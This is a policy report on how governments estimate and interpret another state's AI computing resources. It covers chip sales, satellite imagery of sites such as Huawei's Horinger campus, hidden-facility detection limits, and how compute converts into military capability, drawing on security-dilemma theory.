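# How states should read another state's computing resources: compute as a dual-use input to foundation models

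## The question and the ideas behind it

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, which companies, laboratories and governments install by the thousand in data centers. The same chips can run a shop's customer-service chatbot or an army's planning software. Governments therefore have a reason to find out how much compute their rivals have, but they still need to decide what the figure means.

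One example is the campus of large data center buildings that the technology company Huawei has in Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of the site for Epoch AI, a research organization. They estimate that four of the buildings have room for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and that the three already running hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The H100 is a chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a common unit. One of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, for example, counts as roughly 0.76 of an H100.

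Suppose an official in Washington is reading this estimate. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI sites in China, and Huawei's own documentation suggests it has servers for building and running large models. Cottier and Bye think the campus likely serves a diverse set of users, but the official can't tell who they are by looking at a rooftop. Her counterpart in Beijing has the same problem with a larger site, Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee, which has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

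Observers sometimes know who a site's customers are but not how large the site is. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) toured Galaxy, a campus in the city of Ulanqab, and report in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* that all four of its phases are for two internet companies. They give a planned 800 megawatts of computing equipment, with the first 120 delivered. The builder, Envision Group, claims a planned total of 2 gigawatts and room for a million chips, according to Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026). Different ways of counting may explain some of the gap, but an intelligence service would still have to decide which figure to use.

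The general form of the problem comes from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Alan Hickey (2024) asked whether a state should interpret another state's computing resources "as offensive or defensive". He doubted that those words fit something as basic as compute, and thought that an observer should first ask whether the use is civilian or military. His question applies a much older theory about arms to a new technology, and it is hard to understand without knowing something about both.

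### Chips, models and inputs

An AI chip performs many simple calculations at once. People often call these chips GPUs (graphics processing units) because the design was originally for drawing images. An AI data center is a building that houses thousands of these chips and provides the large amounts of electricity and cooling they need. A state's compute stock is all the AI computing capacity that its government, firms and laboratories own or can use at a given time.

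Much of that capacity goes to foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT are an example. Training builds the model. Developers have it predict the next word in vast amounts of text, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors until it has learned the general patterns in the text. Fine-tuning adapts the trained model with a smaller dataset. In Hickey's military example, a model that can already recognize objects in general could learn to detect an adversary's missile movements after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data. Inference is running the model to get outputs, which happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question.

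Training, fine-tuning and inference all use compute, but in very different amounts. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount in a concentrated effort, and fine-tuning takes far less. Inference uses little per answer, but the total adds up over millions of users. Inference has mattered more since late 2024. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI and International Security* that this is because developers found a way for models to use more compute to reason before they answer, and with it a model can do many tasks that it fails with less. So a state's chips affect what its models can do even after training is over.

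Hickey calls compute, data and algorithms the model inputs because a developer needs all three to build a model. Data is the material the model learns from, and algorithms are the methods by which it learns. Energy and labor matter too, but he counts them under the other three, since electricity powers the chips and people work on everything. Foreign analysts look at compute first largely because it is the bulky input. Somebody can copy a dataset or code onto a drive and walk out with it, whereas a hundred thousand chips need buildings, power lines and cooling towers.

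Pruet and colleagues also look at computing because its use has grown so fast. They report that developers built the largest models of early 2026 with more than ten billion times the computing used for the largest models of 2010, and that performance improved steadily over that period. They roughly estimate that the United States now has more than five million GPUs for AI alone. They leave open whether computing will become a decisive resource for national power. Like Hickey, they are at OpenAI, which has a gigawatt-scale campus in Texas and an interest in how governments answer that question.

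Compute is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A cluster of chips that a weather service uses to model the climate could also run simulations for military planners. The trained model is dual-use as well. Hickey's example is a model that helps doctors with diagnoses and that an army could adapt for battlefield triage.

Latent capability is military capability that a state does not have but could produce from resources it already holds. The term is most familiar from nuclear weapons. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations has no bomb, but it is closer to one than a country without an enrichment plant, and its neighbors know it. Compute is further removed from military use than uranium. In Hickey's account, inputs such as compute give a state the latent capacity to produce foundation models, which somebody must then turn into something an army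 can use.

How quickly a government could harness computing for a national purpose matters as much as how many chips the country has. Pruet and colleagues suggest a measure called Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a government's decision to do this and when the capacity is online. A country with many chips scattered among private firms might get little help from them in a crisis against an adversary that had tied a smaller stock closely to its military and intelligence services.

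### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the fact that no authority enforces agreements between states. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe and prompt them to respond. This is the security dilemma. Britain, for instance, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever British ministers intended.

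The theory distinguishes security-seeking states, which arm only to be safe, from expansionist states, which would use superior power to gain at others' expense. (Jervis calls them status-quo powers and aggressors.) Wars caused by expansionist states are unsurprising. It is more troubling that even two security-seeking states can arm against each other, because neither can see the other's motives and because a government that is sincere today cannot bind its successor.

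The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is the offense-defense balance, or whether it is easier and cheaper to attack or to defend with the technology of the time. This balance depends partly on how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it must spend less than a dollar, each round of arming calls for a smaller response and the arms race settles down. The balance also depends on whether it is better to strike first or to wait with the forces already in place. If striking first has the advantage, a crisis can become a war that neither side planned.

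The other variable is offense-defense distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell forces suited to attack from forces suited to defense. Jervis argues that the distinction holds even for weapons that serve both purposes, and that it depends on who would want the weapon if the other side did not have it. German tanks, for example, led the thrust through the Ardennes that defeated France in 1940, and a concentrated French armored reserve would have been the best means of stopping it. But France, he argues, would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, whereas Germany would have needed them even against a France without any, because nothing else gave it a chance of breaking through the French lines.

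Put together, the two variables give four possible worlds. A "posture" here is a state's mix of forces and plans for using them.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states may still find ways to be safe together |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; others get a warning | Doubly stable |

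When offense has the advantage over defense and the two postures look alike, a state that only wants security cannot protect itself without threatening others. Defenses cost too much for the protection they give, so it buys the same offensive weapons an expansionist state would buy. Its neighbors cannot tell which kind of state they face, and waiting to find out is dangerous because whoever moves first may win quickly.

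The security dilemma eases somewhat if either condition changes. If defense has the advantage, a state can survive misjudging its neighbor, so it can react slowly and with restraint. Jervis thinks that for most of history, offensive and defensive postures have been hard to tell apart, but attacking has usually been harder than defending. If the postures look different, an expansionist state has to buy recognizably offensive weapons before it attacks, which gives others time to prepare.

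No period fits the worst case exactly, but Europe before 1914 comes close. Its decision makers believed that attack had a great advantage, but in the war that followed, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming one. Jervis argues that if they had understood the technology, they would have been living in the doubly stable world. Their mistaken belief was enough to produce the arms races and the rush to mobilize.

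Railways, one of Jervis's cases, are a closer parallel to data centers than tanks are. They carried both goods and armies, and the great powers argued about them constantly. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a "defensive advantage" if only Britain built one, and Russia would gain an "offensive advantage" if only Russia did. The memorandum did not cover the possibility that neither would build. Jervis also observes that a transport link alarms other states more when it has no commercial value, since only a military reason for it remains, but most data centers have plenty of commercial value.

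### From chips to a decision

To get from a satellite image of Horinger to a policy, the official in Washington has to reason through five steps: stock, capability, use, intent and response. Each step depends on the one before it, so an early mistake affects every later step.

The stock is the amount of compute the rival has. For the Horinger site alone, the top of the estimated range is almost four times the bottom. A national figure would also have to include every other site, including any that no analyst has found, and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

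Capability is what the rival could do with its computing resources, especially militarily. This depends on more than chips, because the rival also needs data, algorithms, people and armed forces that can use the result. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it, and less on the technology.

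Use means what the rival is doing with the compute. Hickey's question concerns use, as does the question he would ask first, whether the use is civilian or military. An observer might try to answer by looking at the chips, or wait and look at the finished models and where the rival deploys them, which Hickey treats as separate stages.

Intent here means whether the rival is security-seeking or expansionist. Even knowing exactly how the rival uses its compute would not settle this, because the two kinds of state often want the same things. An expansionist state may build defenses, as Hitler did with a line of forts. A security-seeking state may want offensive weapons if defense is too expensive, if it expects to have to retake lost territory, or if it has promised to aid an ally. Intent can also change with a new government, which would inherit the same data centers.

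Response is what the observing state then does. It may do nothing, build more compute of its own, limit the rival's access to chips, or open talks. The response can be too strong or too weak. A state that mistakes a security-seeking rival for an expansionist one arms with less restraint, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. Between the world wars, Britain and France worried about making that mistake and were slow to alarm Germany, which turned out to want more than it had. If a state responds to Horinger by building a larger data center at home, analysts in Beijing will have to estimate that new stock and work through the same four links.

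## How much compute another state has

To estimate how much compute China has, analysts usually start with the chips rather than trying to find and measure every data center, because few companies make the chips and most of those companies report to investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines those reports with analysts' estimates and press coverage. By the end of 2025, buyers worldwide had received chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

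### Chips sold and shipped

Sales figures show what chipmakers delivered, which is more than what was running. The first buyer may only assemble servers for someone else, and the servers then have to be installed. If that takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million were in service at the end of 2025, and if it takes two, about 12 million were.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google, a tenth of what all the major chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. If total sales kept to the trend throughout 2026, the world's stock would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

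Huawei has no stock market listing, so analysts estimate its output from the parts it can get. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which China struggles to make. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The memory supply is uncertain, but the ranking doesn't depend on an exact figure. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

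H100-equivalents also introduce error because they compare chips by their peak speed at simple calculations, while real work depends on memory and software too. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 1.5 million of them in China as 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it is arguably better than an H100 at inference. An observer who used the standard unit to estimate China's capacity to run models would therefore underrate its H20s.

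Customs records can show where chips go after they are sold. Epoch AI used them, along with data on domestic production, to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. But customs records are poor at identifying AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, has to use a general customs category for processors and controllers as a stand-in. The totals can also mislead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chip production, but its *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) finds only $40 billion of recorded chip imports for 2023, or 3% of the world total. Many chips presumably enter the country inside finished products.

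A mismatch between two countries' trade records can point to smuggled compute. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smuggling, and estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

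One piece of news can shift a range that wide. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI reports that US prosecutors then accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk raised the low end of its assumptions to account for the case, and its median rose to 312,000.

### Buildings and power

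Satellite images show where computing resources are, which sales figures don't. At Horinger, analysts measured the cooling equipment on the buildings, worked out how much heat it could remove, and used that to calculate how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then estimated which chips Huawei could have installed by then. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an account in the Spanish technology press, puts their estimate at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

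The images also show when a building starts operating. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, one building had a crane over it in March 2026 and no water vapor above its cooling towers, so the analysts left it out of the count. They added it in May, when they could see moving fans and parked cars. The site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026.

Analysts checked their figure of 286 megawatts for the computing equipment against the electrical substation, which suggested 304 megawatts, and the backup generators, which suggested 230. Those two numbers differ by about a third, a much narrower spread than in the estimate of H100-equivalents. Most of the uncertainty therefore seems to come from what is inside the buildings, including which chips Huawei installed and how many racks are full.

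Power figures alone have the same weakness. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, the 170 megawatts running at Horinger would supply about 152,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the estimate for the site. Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work, so an analyst who assumed the site used American chips would overestimate its compute.

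Company accounts can also help estimate compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025, and dividing this by plausible rental prices gives a total broadly similar to the power method's. But a cloud company's accounts seldom identify its customers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

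Adding up known sites gives an estimate of each country's share of computing power, but it misses sites nobody has found. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The customs method put China at 10%, but it covers all chips since 2022, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't show that China's share fell.

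### China's official figure

China's National Data Administration, a government agency, put the country's "intelligent computing power", meaning capacity for AI, at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaFLOPS is a million billion (10¹⁵) calculations per second.

To compare this with other estimates, an analyst needs to know how precise the calculations are. AI chips can work with 16-bit numbers or with coarser 8-bit numbers, and they are typically twice as fast with the coarser ones. Epoch AI's data for Horinger gives the conversion. Its 81,000 H100-equivalents can do 1.60 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ for each H100. The 16-bit speed is half of that, about 0.99 × 10¹⁵. So the official total works out as follows:

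- If it counts 16-bit operations: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents
- If it counts 8-bit operations: 1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 0.8 million H100-equivalents

Both results assume "dense" operations, which exclude a shortcut that doubles some chips' advertised speed by skipping zeros. Global Times doesn't give the precision.

Outside estimates make 16-bit the more likely precision for China's official figure. ChinaTalk counts about 460,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese buyers imported legally, 452,000 that smugglers brought in and 904,000 that Chinese companies made, for a total of 1.8 million. If the official figure were 8-bit, China would be reporting less compute than ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese-made chips alone. The comparison isn't conclusive, because ChinaTalk counts chips sold, some of which may not have been running yet, and the owners of smuggled chips have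 little reason to declare them.

China had 2,592 exaFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported from a computing conference in Hunan. This newer figure has the same ambiguity, since it would equal 2.6 million H100-equivalents if measured at 16-bit precision but 1.3 million at 8-bit.

The two Chinese figures are hard to reconcile. Growth of 146% implies about 1,054 exaFLOPS in September 2025. To reach 1,590 by December, China's capacity would have had to grow 51% in three months, and then only 63% in the next nine. China may have rushed to install capacity at the end of 2025, or the two totals may cover different facilities.

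The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a higher estimate for 2026. It puts China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them abroad and accessed remotely, according to a Russian report on the study, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

| Estimate for China | What it covers | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Global Times, end of 2025 | Official "intelligent computing power" | 1.6 if 16-bit, 0.8 if 8-bit |
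| ChinaTalk, chips sold through about the end of 2025 | Chips in China, including smuggled ones | 1.8 |
| ChinaTalk, same period | The same chips plus those reached remotely | 2.8 (90% range 1.8 to 4.8) |
| 24 Chasa, September 2026 | AI computing power reported for China | 2.6 if 16-bit, 1.3 if 8-bit |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews, 2026 | Chips in China plus those reached remotely | 4.6 |

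In *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, ChinaTalk also worked backward from the computing that China's AI companies would need to train and run their models. The two approaches produced similar estimates, of 2.5 to 2.8 million. That agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk says it is confident only that its number is right within an order of magnitude.

### How large a hidden facility could be

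Analysts can estimate a state's total compute without finding every facility by counting chips as manufacturers sell them. The state might still have a facility that nobody outside it knows about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the number of chips missing from the records to estimate how large such a facility could be.

Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million chips, apparently measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which would be the upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

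A state's hidden compute would probably be much smaller in practice than the count of missing chips suggests. Researchers estimate that a million H100-equivalents would need about a gigawatt of power, and they think even 100,000 in one place would be difficult to hide. But the count could also be too low. Epoch AI notes that the ownership data covers only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips. It therefore omits smaller Chinese manufacturers, whose output ChinaTalk puts at about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Chips that researchers have traced to a company may also have since moved elsewhere, as the Supermicro allegations suggest.

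Satellites can reliably find a facility that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if its owner doesn't try to hide it. Below that size, AI data centers are hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial buildings. This threshold comes from a single open study, in which a computer program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small number of cases, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

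Observers can't identify an AI facility by its electricity use either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and many of them do other kinds of computing. They conclude that if a state is actively hiding a facility, observers can't rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger falls within that range, but Huawei announced it, so the analysts knew where to look.

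Missing one site of 10,000 H100-equivalents barely changes the national total, since it is less than 1% of the compute that ChinaTalk places in China. It matters more to an official worried about a particular secret project. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing a given model needs. At the rate they cite, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later. They also expect developers to get better at training one model across several data centers, so a size limit for single sites would miss more and more of the relevant computing. For these reasons, they would track chips from the fewer than 20 plants that make them and rely less on searching for buildings.

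### Whose compute counts

Even with a perfect list of chips, the official would still have to decide which ones count as China's. ChinaTalk's estimate includes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Oracle, an American cloud company. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance uses them, the official could count them as Malaysian by location, American by ownership or Chinese by use.

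Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, so those a laboratory rents are counted as the cloud company's. OpenAI, for example, uses an enormous amount of compute but owns very little of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five companies are American, but some of their data centers are in other countries, so 71% isn't the share located in the United States.

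Whether to count compute that Chinese firms can reach abroad through the cloud changes China's total by more than half. ChinaTalk estimates this compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It is the largest item in ChinaTalk's total and the least certain, partly because ChinaTalk considers American controls on remote access weak or nonexistent. The Institute for Progress also estimates about 1 million for 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

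Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad should count in an estimate of what those firms can build this year, but probably not in planning for a war, because the host governments or the companies that own the chips could cut off access. Beijing would still have access to chips in China, whoever owned them.

Data centers in the Gulf states will make it harder to judge how much compute a state has. The Emirati company G42 plans to build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and run it with several American companies. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the campus will have the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips by 2030, as much as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. If compute is counted by location, the United Arab Emirates would count as a leading AI power even if American firms used most of the chips.

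Governments own little of the world's compute. The companies that Epoch AI could name hold 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78%. Governments could own at most the remaining 22%, and much of that belongs to smaller companies and Chinese buyers. Chips labeled "Chinese" in the ownership data do not necessarily belong to the government, though the data doesn't show how much state-owned companies hold. China's new national platform for sharing computing power can direct 110,000 petaFLOPS, according to Global Times, or about 7% of the official total for 2025.

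A count of government-owned chips would leave out most of the computing power a state could use, because a government can rent more from its companies or, in an emergency, order them to help.

None of these methods shows what the chips are used for. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but outside estimates from earlier that year suggest that roughly half of its chips were used to choose posts and advertisements for its users rather than to work on advanced AI models. Analysts know less about the large Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, 50% more than Horinger, but lists the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance".

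## What compute adds to military power

China's navy might want a system that uses satellite images and radio intercepts to locate an opponent's ships for a commander. Someone would have to train a foundation model, fine-tune it on military data, connect it to sensors, weapons and command systems, and keep it running. The chips at a site like Horinger could help, and a shortage of compute would slow the training and limit how widely the navy could run the finished system. Fine-tuning the model and connecting it to military systems depend more on data, testing and organization than on compute.

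### From a trained model to a working system

Training a leading model needs the most chips at one time. But Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that chips aren't enough on their own, because a large training run is also a hard engineering problem that takes talented researchers.

A navy rarely has to train a model itself. It can take one that a company has already trained for civilian customers, and some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish theirs for anyone to download. The company's chips then matter more to the navy than its own, because they help determine how good the model is.

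Fine-tuning a model takes few chips, but it requires the right data. Hickey warns that a model will give inaccurate results if somebody has tampered with its fine-tuning data, or if the data is biased or doesn't match the conditions in which the model will be used. A navy fine-tuning a model to identify ships would need pictures of the right ships, in bad weather and under camouflage, labeled by people who can identify them. Armed forces that haven't fought recently have few wartime examples to use.

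Chinese researchers consider a lack of varied real-world data an obstacle to recognition by unmanned systems, according to an account by Syria's state news agency, SANA (2026), of a report to the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission suggests that Russia's experience with drones in Ukraine could provide useful information. Extra compute might help a little by letting the navy simulate scenes it has never photographed, but a simulation can only include what its makers know about the enemy.

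Connecting a foundation model to weapons takes hardware. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile-defense system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles. A model might also learn to predict the path of a longer-range missile, but Aegis would probably need different hardware to shoot it down.

The navy would also have to test how often the system mistakes a fishing boat for a destroyer, and whether an opponent can trick it. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that a commercial foundation model gives adversaries more ways to attack the military system that uses it. They think armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial models. If a navy did this but still wanted a large general model, it would have to train its own, which would take far more compute.

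Then officers have to change how they work. If a ship's position takes six hours to get through the chain of command, it hardly matters how quickly the model found it.

Compute matters again once many people or machines use the model. A headquarters can send its questions to a data center, but a drone whose radio link is jammed needs a chip on board. Hickey expects most inference to stay in data centers because small devices have little space and power. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that openly available models lower the compute needed to deploy AI effectively, and that China could build advantages from its factories' data even if controls on training chips work.

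### What one large cluster can do

A numerical example shows the difference between these steps. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100s, somewhat more than the estimate for Horinger, runs for 90 days at 40% utilization, meaning that it averages 40% of its peak speed. Each chip's peak is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so the cluster averages about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

A token is a word or part of a word, and parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Running a model takes about 2 operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each one the model uses for that token. Fine-tuning takes about 6, because the program also has to calculate how to correct the parameters. For a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) active parameters:

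- **All the cluster's work in 90 days:** 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations
- **Inference with all of that:** 3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens
- **Fine-tuning on a billion tokens:** 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 15 seconds of the cluster's time

The 90 days of work would total 3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for one very large training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

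If the owner ran a finished model instead, the cluster could process up to about 200 million tokens per second. That would be enough for two million copies working at once, each processing 100 tokens per second. The real number would be lower, because chips often wait for data from memory while they generate text.

The fine-tuning takes about one 500,000th of the 90 days of computing, and even a thousand attempts would take the cluster only a little over four hours. The chips for fine-tuning therefore add almost nothing to the conversion cost, which is the money, time and expertise needed to turn a civilian capability into a military one. Hickey includes research for the military use, combining the model with military hardware, testing, and making the model work with existing defense systems.

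The fifteen seconds covers only the arithmetic. Collecting and checking a billion tokens of useful military material could take months or years. Some methods, such as having the model practice in thousands of simulated battles, also need far more computing. But a state with a good civilian model has usually already done most of the computing for a military version. Its rivals shouldn't expect to see a second, military training run. Cutting off its chips at that point would do more to limit how widely it can use the military version than to stop it from making one.

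### The comparison with uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives compute a much larger role. It compares AI chips to uranium, which a state had to control to build nuclear weapons or stop others from building them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track the location of high-end chips, much as they track fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction).

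Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if AI systems can do most of the work people do, a country with more chips can run more of these systems, which could help it outcompete others economically and do military research. They think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up every later military innovation. It might lead to a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure, or a way to locate nuclear submarines. They also think rivals might sabotage a project that came close to building superintelligence.

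The cluster arithmetic supports part of this argument. Two million copies of a model that could do useful weapons research would be a huge military asset, and the number of copies would depend directly on the number of chips. But the argument mostly concerns systems much more capable than the ones armed forces are buying now. It also applies less to a model that only translates intercepts, because a navy has a limited number of intercepts to translate.

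The comparison with uranium is useful for counting chips, which are also bulky and come from few plants, but less useful for judging capability. Every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas an army can copy a trained model's files to other machines without repeating the training. A bomb also needs a physical minimum of fissile material, while the computing needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling.

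*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the analogy say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses across the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for instance by showing which nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show that counting chips measures military power the way counting warheads might.

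In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that an adversary can build dangerous systems for specific tasks with specialized data, efficient algorithms and ordinary hardware. They reject the idea that danger grows with the computing used to train a model. Ukraine's military, for example, runs models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models (LLMs). It runs them on Jetson Orins, small Nvidia computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200, a data center chip.

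Another example, close to what the navy wants, is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A navy with pictures like these might not need a foundation model to identify ships, in which case a satellite analyst in Washington would have no large training run to look for.

Khlaaf and colleagues likewise argue that a narrow model can outperform a general one at a specific military task. They also discuss Gospel and Lavender, AI systems that Israel used in Gaza, and say that these systems' use of fallible personal data contributed to a high civilian death toll. Neither system is a foundation model, and more chips would not have made the data more reliable.

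Some dangerous scientific models also take little compute to train. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ operations. They note that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. The 100,000-chip cluster would perform that many operations in about two and a half seconds.

These cases show that a state can build something dangerous without a great deal of compute, but not that a great deal of compute adds little. A small model on a drone can recognize a vehicle, but it can't summarize a thousand intercepted messages or write software to break into a network. Gupta and Reddie also point out that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that complied with American export rules. Those were still Nvidia chips, so the case is better evidence of what the rules allowed than of whether compute matters.

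Pilz and colleagues help explain why both sides have good examples. Compute becomes more efficient as chips of the same performance get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Greater efficiency lets more people build a model of a given quality (the access effect) and lets everyone build a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

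In image recognition, algorithmic progress alone halved the required computing about every nine months. If that rate applied to the 100,000-chip training run, a rival could repeat it three years later with about 6,250 H100s. But by then the owner of the 100,000 chips could get as much from them as from 1.6 million at the start, so the rival would match the original model and still be behind. This assumes that both have the same algorithms and train their own models. If the leader publishes its model or a spy copies it, the rival doesn't even need the 6,250 chips.

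The value of the leader's advantage depends on the task. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, and a better model hardly helps once performance is close to it. Computers could already recognize handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger cluster would add almost nothing. But in a contest with an opponent, a small advantage can be worth a lot. Pilz and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the profit.

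Some military tasks have a performance ceiling, such as reading the hull number on a clear photograph of a ship, and Gupta and Reddie are probably right that a modest system can reach it. Other tasks are contests, such as breaking into a defended network, and the side with more compute may keep its advantage there even as both sides improve. A task can also change from one kind to the other. Finding an opponent's ships becomes a contest again once the opponent starts using decoys and camouflage. Even when both sides reach the ceiling, the side with more compute can run more copies of its model, which helps if it has to watch an entire ocean.

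### What armed forces buy

The most detailed public evidence comes from requests that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), send to suppliers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected thousands of these documents. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI in areas such as command, surveillance and targeting. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) uses three years of documents to study which models and chips the PLA wants.

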